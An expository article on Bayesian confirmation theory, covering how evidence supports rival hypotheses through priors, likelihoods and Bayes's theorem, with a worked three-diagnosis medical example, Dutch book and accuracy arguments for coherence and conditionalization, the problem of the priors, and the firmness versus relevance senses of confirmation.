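# Bayesian confirmation theory: how evidence supports a hypothesis against its rivals

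## What confirmation theory asks and the probability it needs

Confirmation theory is the branch of philosophy of science that studies how evidence supports or counts against a hypothesis. Its Bayesian form analyses support in terms of probability, using Bayes's theorem. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, describes it as the predominant approach in late twentieth-century philosophy of science, with many critics but no competitor of similar standing. Its supporters agree on the mathematics but disagree about how to interpret it, above all about whether evidence can support a hypothesis on its own or only one hypothesis over another.

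Philosophers mostly use "confirm" for support that falls short of proof. The word is stronger in ordinary speech, so when a doctor says that a scan confirmed the diagnosis, the patient considers the matter settled.

### Why evidence seldom settles the matter

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in his *Enquiry*, separated truths that thought alone can establish, such as those of geometry, from what he called matters of fact. Unlike a theorem of geometry, a matter of fact can always be denied without contradiction, however good the evidence for it. We can suppose without contradiction, for example, that the sun will not rise tomorrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), many rival hypotheses therefore usually remain compatible with everything a person knows, so even someone with extensive and accurate evidence can draw the wrong conclusion.

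No finite set of observations can verify a general law. The law of gravitation, as Hempel (1945) pointed out in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, covers infinitely many cases, many of them in the future or in a past that nobody can recover. Claims of existence are instead hard to disprove, since a chemist who fails to find a new element has not proved that there is no such element. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help either. Hawthorne notes in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that for any hypothesis, a logician can construct rivals that agree with it on all the evidence so far. Scientists dismiss most of these rivals at once as contrived, but the evidence cannot justify this, since it fits the rivals equally well.

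Suppose a doctor is sure that a patient has exactly one of three conditions, H1, H2 and H3, and a blood test gives a positive result, E. Most patients with H1 test positive, as do a smaller majority of those with H2 and a few of those with H3. Deductive logic doesn't help the doctor, because E is consistent with all three diagnoses and implies none of them. But the result is still informative, and a theory of partial support should explain what the doctor has learned from it, and how much.

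### Two accounts that use logic alone

*A Synthesis of Hempelian and Hypothetico-Deductive Confirmation* (Sprenger 2013) distinguishes two main traditions that tried to explain support without numbers, one of which starts from instances. The French philosopher Jean Nicod proposed in 1924 that a law of the form "all F are G" gains support from an F that is G and loses it from an F that is not, so a white swan supports "all swans are white". Hempel objected that this rule covers only hypotheses of that form and makes support depend on wording. A black raven is an instance of "all ravens are black" but not of "whatever is not black is not a raven", which has the same content. (His insistence that equivalent statements share their evidence led to the ravens paradox, in which a green leaf confirms that all ravens are black.) On his own definition, given in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation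 (II.)* (1945), an observation report confirms a hypothesis, roughly, if it entails what the hypothesis would amount to if only the objects mentioned in the report existed. The definition classes every hypothesis as confirmed, disconfirmed or neutral, without degrees of confirmation. Hempel also required that a consistent report never confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other. He saw the objection that a finite set of measurements may fit several incompatible curves and so seems to support each of them, but he kept the requirement, partly because it limits how strong a hypothesis the evidence can confirm. His definition does not help the doctor, because a positive test entails neither the presence nor the absence of any of the three conditions, so E is neutral towards them all.

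Hypothetico-deductivism, the tradition that starts from successful predictions, reverses the direction of the inference. In its simplest version, E confirms H, given some background assumptions, if H and the assumptions together entail E but the assumptions alone do not. E disconfirms H if H and the assumptions together entail that E is false. This matches the familiar picture of a scientist who derives a prediction and checks it, and it applies to theories about unobservable things, which Hempel's definition cannot connect to observations. But it is too generous. If H entails E, then so does "H, and Mars has two moons", so E confirms the whole conjunction. The background assumptions cause worse trouble. The French physicist Pierre Duhem observed that theories in a mature science entail observable results only with the help of such assumptions, and a defender who may choose them freely can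 always find some that work, such as "if H, then E". When nineteenth-century wave theorists of light deduced the facts of diffraction, particle theorists changed their own assumptions until they could deduce the same facts. By the simple definition, the facts confirmed both theories alike, though the physicists did not think so. Later hypothetico-deductivists added conditions, for instance that the prediction be new or the explanation simple. The simple version has no degrees of confirmation and cannot separate rivals that entail the same result. It also cannot handle a hypothesis that makes the evidence merely probable. None of the three diagnoses entails a positive test, so the verdict on E is again "neutral", although patients with H1 test positive far more often than patients with H3.

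### Degrees of belief as probabilities

Hempel distinguished whether evidence E confirms a hypothesis H from how strongly it does, and thought the first question had to be answered first. Bayesians start with numerical degrees of belief, called credences. Strevens describes an older picture in which a scientist accepts a theory, rejects it, or does neither. The Bayesian scientist instead has a credence in each hypothesis, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true).

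Credences count as probabilities if they obey three axioms:

- No probability is below 0.
- Anything that is bound to be true has probability 1.
- If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The axioms imply other familiar rules, such as P(not-H) = 1 − P(H), which holds because exactly one of H and not-H is true. A person whose credences obey the axioms is called coherent. Bayesians often argue that people ought to be coherent, on the grounds that an incoherent person would accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

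*Confirmation Theory* (Maher 2005) distinguishes two of the meanings of "probability" using a coin that is known to have either heads on both sides or tails on both sides. One sensible answer is that the probability of its landing heads is 1/2. Another is that the probability is either 0 or 1, and nobody yet knows which. The answer "0 or 1" concerns physical probability, which depends on how the coin is made. The answer "1/2" concerns how far the available information supports heads. Confirmation theory needs this meaning, because a scientific theory is either true or false and has no long-run frequency of being true. Maher calls it inductive probability and denies that it is anybody's actual degree of belief, since a scientist who claims that the data make a theory probable cannot defend the claim by proving that she feels confident. Strevens and many other Bayesians do work with degrees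 of belief, but the algebra is the same on either reading.

The central quantity is conditional probability, the probability of one statement on the supposition that another is true:

P(H|E) = P(H & E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above 0.

Reversing the two letters in a conditional probability can change its value greatly. *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from American mortality figures. About 16.6 million Americans alive at the start of 2000 were 75 or older, and 2.4 million Americans of all ages died that year. About 1.36 million people belonged to both groups. For an American picked at random, the probability of dying that year given an age of 75 or more was 1.36/16.6, or 0.082. The probability of being 75 or older given death that year was 1.36/2.4, or 0.57, about seven times as high.

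A partition is a list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true, like the doctor's three conditions. The prior P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior P(H|E) is its probability once the evidence is taken into account. The likelihood P(E|H) is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence. The term is misleading, because in everyday English "the likelihood of H" would mean how probable H is. Likelihoods need not add up to 1 across a partition, since each is the probability of E under a different hypothesis.

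All these quantities also depend on background knowledge, K, which in the medical case includes how the laboratory runs the test and how common each illness is. The full posterior is P(H|E & K), but writers usually leave K out of the formulas as long as it stays fixed.

P(H|E) is part of a person's credences at a single time, before she knows whether E is true. The definitions don't determine what she should believe after learning E. Conditionalization is the additional rule that if she learns E and nothing else, her new credence in H should equal her old P(H|E).

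### Bayes's theorem

The definition of conditional probability yields two expressions for the probability that H and E are both true:

P(H & E) = P(H|E) × P(E)

P(H & E) = P(E|H) × P(H)

The right-hand sides must be equal, and dividing both by P(E) gives Bayes's theorem:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

So the posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, and then divided by the probability of the evidence. That last term may look as if it needed separate information, but a partition supplies it. If exactly one of H1, H2 and H3 is true, then E can occur along with H1, along with H2 or along with H3, and no two of these can happen together. The third axiom allows them to be added:

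P(E) = P(E|H1)P(H1) + P(E|H2)P(H2) + P(E|H3)P(H3)

P(E) is therefore an average of the likelihoods, with the priors as weights.

Suppose that 10% of patients with these symptoms have H1, 50% have H2 and 40% have H3, and that the doctor, knowing nothing else relevant, uses these base rates as priors. Suppose also that laboratory records show a positive result in 80% of patients with H1, 60% of those with H2 and 10% of those with H3.

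| Diagnosis | Prior | Likelihood of E | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| H2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| H3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | P(E) = 0.42 | 1.00 |

Each posterior is the product in its row divided by 0.42. Among a thousand such patients, 100 have H1, and 80 of them test positive; 500 have H2, and 300 of them test positive; 400 have H3, and 40 of them test positive. Of the 420 positive results, 80 come from patients with H1, so the posterior of H1 is 80/420, or about 0.19.

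H1 makes the positive result more probable than either rival does, but it remains much less probable than H2 because its prior probability was low. Reading 0.8 as the probability that the patient has H1 confuses P(E|H1) with P(H1|E). The test still almost doubled the probability of H1, and many Bayesians define confirmation as such a rise. It also raised the probability of H2 from 0.5 to 0.71 and reduced that of H3 to less than a quarter of its former value.

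### The odds form

Often the question is only how two hypotheses compare. Writing out Bayes's theorem for each and dividing one equation by the other makes P(E) cancel:

P(H1|E) / P(H2|E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For H1 against H2, the prior odds are 0.1/0.5, or 1 to 5, and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. The posterior odds are therefore 4 to 15, which matches the 80 and 300 positive patients above. For H1 against H3, the prior odds are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8, so the posterior odds are 2 to 1.

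The odds form involves only the two hypotheses being compared, whereas the ordinary form also requires P(E), which, as Hawthorne observes, is hard to assess for anyone who cannot list every hypothesis worth considering. The odds form also works with vague priors. A doctor might be willing to say only that H2 was between three and eight times as probable as H1 before the test. The test result multiplies the odds of H2 against H1 by 3/4, so H2 is now between 2.25 and 6 times as probable. The doctor therefore knows that H2 is still the more probable diagnosis without having chosen exact prior odds.

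The same rule applies to a hypothesis and its negation. The prior odds of H2 against not-H2 are 0.5 to 0.5, or even. To find P(E|not-H2), the doctor must average the likelihoods of the other two diagnoses, weighted by their priors, which gives (0.08 + 0.04)/0.5 = 0.24. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6/0.24 = 2.5, so the posterior odds are 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.71. This likelihood ratio depends on the priors of H1 and H3, unlike the ratio for H1 against H2.

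As long as the test results are independent of each other given each diagnosis, each new positive would multiply the odds of H1 against H2 by another 4/3, and H1 would overtake H2 after six positives in a row. Real repeat tests may not be independent, because whatever caused a misleading result the first time, such as an unrelated antibody in the patient's blood, may well cause it again.

A likelihood of 0 is the extreme case. If patients with H3 never tested positive, one positive result would reduce the posterior of H3 to 0 whatever its prior, in agreement with deductive logic. The doctor would still have to choose between H1, with a posterior of 0.21, and H2, with a posterior of 0.79.

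## Assigning coherent degrees of belief to rival hypotheses

In her calculation, the doctor assumed that her credences in the three diagnoses obeyed the probability axioms and that she would conditionalize when the test result arrived. Real people often do neither. Someone can be 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and, an hour later with no new evidence, 60% confident that it will stay dry. Bayesians have tried to show what is wrong with this by looking at the bets such a person would accept and at how accurate their credences could be.

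### The betting argument

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the betting argument in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked it out in the 1930s. On both accounts, a person with credence p in a statement should regard $p as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. She should be as willing to sell the bet at that price as to buy it.

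Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay 60 cents for a bet on each that pays $1.00 if it wins. She spends $1.20 and gets $1.00 back because exactly one bet wins, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.4 instead, a bookmaker would buy both bets from her for 80 cents and collect $1.00, and she would again lose 20 cents.

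Other violations of the axioms also lead to a sure loss. Suppose the doctor has credence 0.1 in H1 and 0.5 in H2, but 0.7 in "H1 or H2". She would pay 70 cents for a bet on "H1 or H2" and sell separate bets on H1 and H2 for 10 and 50 cents. She is then 10 cents down whatever happens, because if she collects a dollar on the bet she bought, she owes a dollar on one of the bets she sold. With a credence of 0.6 in "H1 or H2", as the third axiom requires, the loss disappears. In 1955 Kemeny and Lehman independently proved that no finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the argument needs this converse, since a sure loss is no reason to keep the axioms if people who keep them face one too.

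An incoherent person can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and she may know that no bookmaker is around to exploit her. Her incoherence might even make her money. If she sold both weather bets at 60 cents, she would take in $1.20 and pay out $1.00, which Hájek calls a "Czech book". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he answers that sensible people accept bets that look better than fair as well as bets that look exactly fair. A person with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would buy each weather bet at 40 cents and gain 20 cents for certain. So a coherent person can make sure gains too, without being open to sure losses.

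Another difficulty is that the Dutch book argument adds up the dollar prices of separate bets, and prices that are fair one at a time need not be fair together. For example, a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might take either of two $2 gambles but not both. Stating the prizes in units of value (utility) instead of dollars would avoid this. But the usual way of measuring utility, which also goes back to Ramsey, starts from rules about preference that already yield coherent credences, and Hájek remarks that this would make the Dutch book argument redundant.

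The most defensible reading treats the sure loss as a symptom of valuing the same thing inconsistently. A bet that pays $1 if it rains and a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't together guarantee $1, but the incoherent person values them at $1.20 as separate bets and at $1.00 as a guaranteed dollar. This is a defect even if no one ever offers her the bets. Christensen, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), similarly likens being more confident of P than of "P or Q" to believing P while disbelieving "P or Q". The comparison is persuasive, but the betting argument applies only to people whose credences guide what they would pay for things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books concludes that such people, if incoherent, do have a defect in how they evaluate options, but that nobody has shown that all rational credences must guide payment in this way. The axioms also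 demand full confidence in every logical truth, even those not yet proved. No real person meets that standard, so most defenders present coherence as an ideal.

### The accuracy argument

If the police tortured everyone with incoherent credences, it would be imprudent to have them, but the torture would not show that the credences were bad as opinions about the world. Hájek takes this example from Christensen. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), Joyce makes a similar objection to Dutch book arguments and defends coherence without appealing to bets.

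The idea is that a credence in a true statement is more accurate the closer it is to 1, and a credence in a false statement the closer it is to 0. One common score, the Brier score, squares each distance and adds up the squares, so that low totals are good. For credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain:

- If it rains, the errors are 0.4 and 0.6, and the total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.
- If it stays dry, the errors are 0.6 and 0.4, and the total is again 0.52.

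Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. A person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 can therefore work out, before looking at the sky, that this pair is more accurate than hers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better however things turn out, and no coherent set has such an alternative.

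This theorem requires the score to be continuous and strictly proper. A score is strictly proper if a person with coherent credences always expects her own credences to score better than any others. Plain distance, without the squaring, is not strictly proper. Under it, someone with credence 0.6 in rain would expect an error of 0.48 from her own credence and only 0.40 from a credence of 1, so she would want to exaggerate. The argument also fails with plain distance because credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have the same total error, 1.00, as credences of 0.5 and 0.5.

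Much therefore depends on why anyone should accept strictly proper scores. Joyce argued in 2009 that any coherent credences are the only rational response to some evidence. This could not be true if the person who held them rated other credences just as highly. Someone who doubts that rational people must be coherent can fairly object that this premise gives coherent credences a special status from the start. Richard Pettigrew, who has done the most to develop the approach, argued for the same class of scores in 2016, starting instead from the idea that accuracy is closeness to the credences of someone who knows every truth.

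Even with a suitable score, accuracy may conflict with evidence. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagined a person who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, but has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.45 if the coin lands heads and 0.65 if it lands tails. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 score better either way, with 0.405 and 0.605. But any credences that score better than hers either way must abandon 0.7 for heads, which is what her evidence supports. The coherent pair 0.7 and 0.3 scores much worse than hers if the coin lands tails (0.98). Joyce and Pettigrew, as Meacham describes the dispute, replied that accuracy can justify both matching the evidence and coherence, and that the two demands are compatible. The example is also less damaging because her credence of 0.6 in tails already ignores her evidence, since a 0.7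 chance of heads leaves a 0.3 chance of tails.

Jennifer Carr's objection, that adding up penalties can reward having fewer opinions, is harder to answer. The person with credences of 0.5 in "rain" and 0.5 in "no rain" has a total penalty of 0.50, which would fall to 0.25 if she stopped having an opinion about "no rain". Averaging the penalties avoids this, but she would then do best to keep only her certainty in something trivial, such as "it will rain or it won't". The argument works when it compares sets of credences about the same statements, but nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how to compare sets about different statements.

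### Changing credences when evidence arrives

A doctor could have coherent credences on Monday and quite different coherent credences on Tuesday without breaking the probability axioms, so conditionalization needs a separate defence. David Lewis devised a betting argument for it, which Paul Teller published in 1973.

Suppose the doctor is cautious and plans, if the test is positive, to raise her credence in H2 from 0.5 only as far as 0.6, although her P(H2|E) is 0.714. Before the result arrives, a bookmaker who knows her plan sells her three bets at prices she thinks fair:

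- A bet that pays $100 if the patient has H2 and tests positive. Her credence in that combination is 0.30, so she pays $30.
- A bet that pays $71.43 if the test is negative. Her credence in a negative result is 0.58, so she pays $41.43.
- A bet that pays $11.43 if the test is positive. Her credence in a positive result is 0.42, so she pays $4.80.

She has spent $76.23. If the test is negative, she collects $71.43 and has lost $4.80. If it is positive, she collects $11.43 and still holds the $100 bet on H2, which she now values at $60. The bookmaker buys it back at that price, so she has again received $71.43 in total and lost $4.80. If she had planned to move to 0.714, the bookmaker would have had no gap to exploit.

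The bookmaker needs to know her plan in advance, so, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out, nobody can construct these bets against a person who makes no plan and decides what to think when the result comes. The argument therefore counts only against planning to do something other than conditionalize, which is weaker than showing that people must conditionalize. Sure losses over time are also an unreliable sign of irrationality. A similar set of bets works against anyone who violates a principle called Reflection, which requires a person's credence in a claim, conditional on her later having credence r in it, to be r. Christensen's counterexample is a man who has just swallowed a drug that will convince him, within the hour, that he can fly. He would be foolish to defer to his future opinion, even though refusing to do so exposes him to the bets. Rachael Briggs answers that the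 bets against him reveal only his distrust of his later judgment, whereas the bets against the cautious doctor reveal a conflict within her present outlook. That seems right, though no one has yet stated the difference precisely.

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that for any strictly proper score, the plans with the best expected accuracy are exactly the plans to conditionalize. The doctor's thousand imagined patients illustrate this. Of the 420 who test positive, 300 have H2 and 120 do not. If she adopts a credence of 0.6 in H2 for all 420, her squared errors total 300 × 0.16 + 120 × 0.36 = 91.2. If she conditionalizes, she adopts 300/420, or about 0.714, and her squared errors total 85.7, the lowest total that any single credence can give.

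This proof calculates expectations from the person's own prior, so conditionalizing also looks best to someone with absurd priors. The proof also assumes that she maximizes expected value. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow showed that a person who gives extra weight to bad outcomes should plan to update by a different rule. In 2020, Briggs and Pettigrew gave a proof that doesn't use expectations. They added the score of the prior to the score of the plan and proved that anyone who plans not to conditionalize could have had another prior and another plan with a better total in every possible case.

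These arguments also concern plans, and a person might ask why she should stick to hers once she has the evidence. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew answered that she should adopt the credences with the highest expected accuracy, calculated from her old credences over only the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. If accuracy is measured by a strictly proper score, these are again the credences she would get by conditionalizing.

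Conditionalization applies when a person becomes certain of E. If the line on the test strip is faint and the doctor is only 80% sure it is there, she can use Richard Jeffrey's generalization, which takes a weighted average of the two possible posteriors. Her credence in H2 is 0.714 given a positive result and 0.345 given a negative one, so it becomes 0.8 × 0.714 + 0.2 × 0.345, or about 0.64.

### What coherence leaves open

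Suppose nobody had recorded how common the three conditions are. The doctor starts with the same priors as before, but they now rest on judgment. A colleague accepts the same likelihoods but starts with different priors.

| Diagnosis | Likelihood of E | Doctor's prior | Doctor's posterior | Colleague's prior | Colleague's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
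| H2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| H3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The doctor and the colleague are both coherent and both conditionalize, yet they reach different diagnoses. The positive result raises the doctor's credence in H2 but slightly lowers the colleague's, from 0.20 to 0.19, because the colleague already expected a positive result with probability 0.62, and H2 gives it a probability of only 0.6. This disagreement is an example of the problem of the priors. Easwaran, in *Bayesianism II* (2011), calls this problem perhaps the biggest for Bayesian confirmation theory, since it seems to undermine the objectivity of science. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, ranks it as the most significant obstacle to any broadly Bayesian account of evidence.

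Permissive Bayesians, usually called subjective Bayesians, accept the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the disagreement with an urn that contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. De Finetti allowed any credence that the next ball will be black, provided that it coheres with the person's other credences. Jeffrey also ruled out 0 and 1. Objective Bayesians such as the physicist E. T. Jaynes insist on 1/2, because a person who knows nothing about the colours should not change her credences if someone swaps the labels. The strongest form of the objective view, the Uniqueness Thesis, holds that there is exactly one rational set of credences for each body of evidence.

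Sophie Horowitz has used the accuracy framework against permissivism. Suppose any credence between 0.3 and 0.6 in some statement is rational. A person at 0.31 must expect the irrational credence 0.29 to be more accurate than the rational credence 0.59, so it is hard to see why staying within the rational range matters. A permissivist can answer that people reasonably differ in how much they fear being badly wrong. Pettigrew showed that if a range of attitudes to this risk is rational, so is a range of priors.

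### Adding constraints

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to get the missing probabilities from logic. He treated the probability of a hypothesis on some evidence as a logical relation between two sentences, the same for everybody. If each of three patients either has or lacks some feature F, there are eight complete descriptions of the group, and Carnap initially gave each a probability of 1/8. But then learning that the first two patients have F leaves the probability that the third has it at 1/2, so nobody could learn from experience. Carnap instead gave a probability of 1/4 to each possible number of patients with F (none, one, two or three), divided equally among the descriptions that fit that number. After two patients with F, the probability that the third has it then rises to 3/4. Norton concludes in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (2011) that the probability calculus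 did not justify learning from examples, since Carnap chose the probabilities to get that result.

The best-known symmetry rule is the principle of indifference, under which a person with no reason to favour any possibility gives them all equal credence. Each of the three diagnoses then has a prior of 1/3, and after a positive test H1 leads with 0.53 against 0.40 for H2. But if a textbook divides H2 into two subtypes that both produce positive results 60% of the time, each of the four conditions has a prior of 1/4, and the same test result puts H2 as a whole ahead of H1, with 0.57 against 0.38.

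Continuous quantities cause the same difficulty. Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, repeats van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 1 and 3 inches. If every length is equally probable, the probability that the next cube is more than 2 inches wide is 1/2. If every volume between 1 and 27 cubic inches is equally probable, that probability is 19/26, or about 0.73. Jaynes proposed looking for the distribution that gives the same answer under both descriptions. Such a distribution exists, and it gives about 0.37.

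However, his method fails for a puzzle by the mathematician Richard von Mises about a 10cc mixture that contains at least 1cc each of water and wine. The distribution that treats the water-to-wine and wine-to-water ratios alike gives a probability of 1/2 that at least half of the mixture is wine. Applying the same distribution to the share of wine in the total gives about 0.27. Jaynes conceded that he did not see how to apply his method to this case.

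A less ambitious constraint, Lewis's Principal Principle (1980), links credence to physical chance. A person who knows that the chance of an event is x should have credence x in it, unless she has information that bypasses the chance, such as a reliable crystal ball's prediction. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) presents a betting argument for the principle, and Pettigrew has an accuracy argument. According to every possible chance function, he argues, a person who matches the chances has higher expected accuracy than one who does not. That argument assumes that rational people defer to chances in the first place. The principle accounts for much of the agreement among Bayesians about likelihoods, because a hypothesis often states the chance of the evidence outright. It seldom helps with priors. A doctor who knows the base rates can use them as priors, but no one knows a base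 rate for the truth of theories like general relativity.

Weisberg informally estimates that most Bayesians accept something close to conditionalization and the Principal Principle, and perhaps indifference in limited cases. That leaves a lot of room for disagreement about initial degrees of belief.

### Whether evidence washes out the priors

Permissive Bayesians often reply that the choice of priors matters less as evidence accumulates. Leonard Savage proved a theorem of this kind in 1954. It assumes a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true and all of which have priors above 0. Each hypothesis assigns definite probabilities to the possible observations, no two hypotheses assign all the same probabilities, and the observations are independent given each hypothesis. Under these assumptions, the probability that the true hypothesis has a posterior close to 1 approaches 1 as observations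 accumulate.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins dropped the independence assumption in 1962. They showed that if two people agree about which events have probability 0 and keep conditionalizing on the same evidence, each must assign probability 1 to the claim that their predictions about future observations will converge.

Suppose the patient has H2 and repeated tests are independent. After ten tests with six positives, the doctor's credence in H2 is 0.93 and the colleague's is 0.49. After 100 tests with 60 positives, both credences are above 0.999. Their odds for H1 against H2 still differ by a factor of 15, as they did at the start, but both odds are now so small that the difference no longer matters.

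The theorems establish agreement only in the long run, with no limit on how long it takes. For any finite body of evidence, some coherent priors are extreme enough to prevent agreement. A third physician who began with odds of 35,000 to 1 for H1 over H2 would be undecided between them after the hundred tests. No evidence can raise a prior of 0. If two hypotheses give the same probability to every possible observation, the odds between them never change, so the theorems give no reason to expect agreement about them. The near-certainty of agreement in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is also calculated from each person's own priors, which are in dispute. Convergence therefore explains why scientists with a lot of shared data often agree, but it does not show that anyone's present credences are reasonable.

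### Whether a probability can express ignorance

Norton thinks the trouble with priors starts with the third axiom, additivity. Because P(H) and P(not-H) must add up to 1, a low credence in H means a high credence in not-H. Probabilities therefore range from belief to disbelief, and leave no value for someone who has no idea either way.

A person who knows nothing about the three diagnoses cannot coherently have the same credence in H1, H2, H3 and "H1 or H2". Complete ignorance seems to call for equal credences, since she has no more reason to believe "H1 or H2" than any one of the diagnoses. But additivity makes her credence in "H1 or H2" the sum of her credences in H1 and H2, so all four credences can be equal only if they are 0, and her credences in the three diagnoses must add up to 1.

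Norton adds that no prior is neutral about what comes later. He describes conditionalization as "refute and rescale" because the evidence eliminates some possibilities and the rest keep their old proportions. The 80, 300 and 40 patients who test positive were in those proportions before the test. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) retells a well-known calculation about sunrises that shows how much an innocent-looking prior can settle. Laplace treated every possible long-run frequency of sunrises as equally probable. After n sunrises, the probability of another is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), but the probability that the sun will always rise stays at 0. The data did not determine the choice between this prior and that of Harold Jeffreys, who gave the law that the sun always rises a prior of 1/2, which makes the law's probability after n sunrises (n + 1)/(n + 2) as well.

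A subjective Bayesian can reply that priors express opinions and that nobody is completely ignorant of anything she can formulate, just as a doctor who has heard of three diseases knows something about them. This reply is reasonable for the doctor but less convincing for someone who has just encountered three unfamiliar hypotheses and has to assign them exact probabilities.

Many Bayesians therefore give up the single number. On the imprecise view, a person's state of opinion is a set of probability functions, so that her credence in rain might be everything from 0.4 to 0.6. Each function in the set is additive, but the set as a whole need not lean either way. The betting argument does not rule this out once buying and selling prices may differ. If she will pay at most 40 cents for a bet on rain or on no rain, and will sell either for no less than 60, no bookmaker can trap her. (A more radical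 alternative, the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief functions, drops additivity and lets a person assign 0 to both H and not-H.)

The accuracy argument is less favorable to imprecise degrees of belief. Miriam Schoenfield proved in 2017 that, under plausible conditions on how accuracy is scored, for every imprecise state there is a precise one that is exactly as accurate in every possible case, so accuracy alone could never require anyone to be imprecise. Jason Konek replies that no single score is right for everyone, because a score also reflects a person's attitude to the risk of error, and that every coherent imprecise state is best by some legitimate score.

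Imprecise credences can also prevent learning. Suppose the doctor has ruled out H2 and can't decide how to divide her credence between H1 and H3. If she represents complete ignorance by including every credence in H1 strictly between 0 and 1, a positive test multiplies the odds for each credence by 8, but the resulting range is still every credence between 0 and 1. No number of positive tests will narrow it. If she starts with 0.1 to 0.9 instead, one positive result moves the range to between 0.47 and 0.99, and three independent positives put all of it above 0.98. She can learn from the test only because she excluded the most extreme priors beforehand.

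## Deciding what it means for evidence to confirm a hypothesis

Bayesians have two definitions of "confirms", and they give opposite answers about whether the positive test confirmed H1. The test almost doubled the doctor's credence in H1, to 0.19, which looks like support. But the patient probably does not have H1, and few doctors would call the diagnosis confirmed.

On the first definition, confirmation as firmness, E confirms H if P(H|E) is above some threshold. The threshold has to be at least 1/2, because otherwise the same evidence could confirm both H and its negation. On the second, relevance confirmation, E confirms H if P(H|E) is greater than P(H), disconfirms H if it is smaller, and is irrelevant to H if the two are equal. With a threshold of 1/2, the definitions give these verdicts on the blood test:

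| Statement | Prior | Posterior | Does E confirm it by firmness? | Does E confirm it by relevance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | No | Yes |
| H2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| H3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | No | No |
| not-H1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | Yes | No |
| H1 or H3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | No | No |

In ordinary speech, "confirm" can have either of two senses. Salmon's example in *Confirmation and Relevance* is the claim that experiments have confirmed the special theory of relativity. The speaker may mean that the theory is now almost certain, or only that particular observations, such as measurements of how long fast-moving mesons live, have left it better supported than before. A hypothesis's probability could even rise with one observation after another but level off at 1/4, so that the evidence kept confirming it in the second sense but never confirmed it in the first.

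Maher argues that neither definition quite matches the everyday meaning of "confirm". Under the firmness definition, the fact that it is raining confirms that triangles have three sides, because the claim about triangles was already certain. Under the relevance definition, a head on the first of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin confirms that all 1,000 will land heads, because it doubles the tiny probability of that outcome. People wouldn't ordinarily call either case confirmation. Both concepts are worth naming, but using the same name for both causes confusion.

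### Carnap's ambiguity and Popper's criticism

Carnap used both senses of confirmation in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the most thorough treatment of the subject up to then. He set out to define when E confirms H, when E confirms H more than some other evidence confirms some other hypothesis, and the degree to which E confirms H. He defined the first by relevance, so that E confirms H when it raises H's probability, but he defined the other two by firmness, which is H's posterior probability.

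In 1954 Karl Popper criticized the mixing of two senses of confirmation, a rise in a hypothesis's probability and a high probability given the evidence. He later illustrated the problem with the throw of a fair die. Learning that the number is even raises the probability of "six" from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not six" from 5/6 to 2/3. The information therefore supports "six" and undermines "not six", but "not six" is still twice as probable. Anyone who calls the posterior probability a degree of confirmation must say that the information confirms "six", does not confirm "not six", and yet confirms "not six" to a higher degree than "six". Popper compared this to saying that one thing is warm, a second is not warm, and the second is warmer than the first. Carnap's own book had given that combination as an example of a contradiction.

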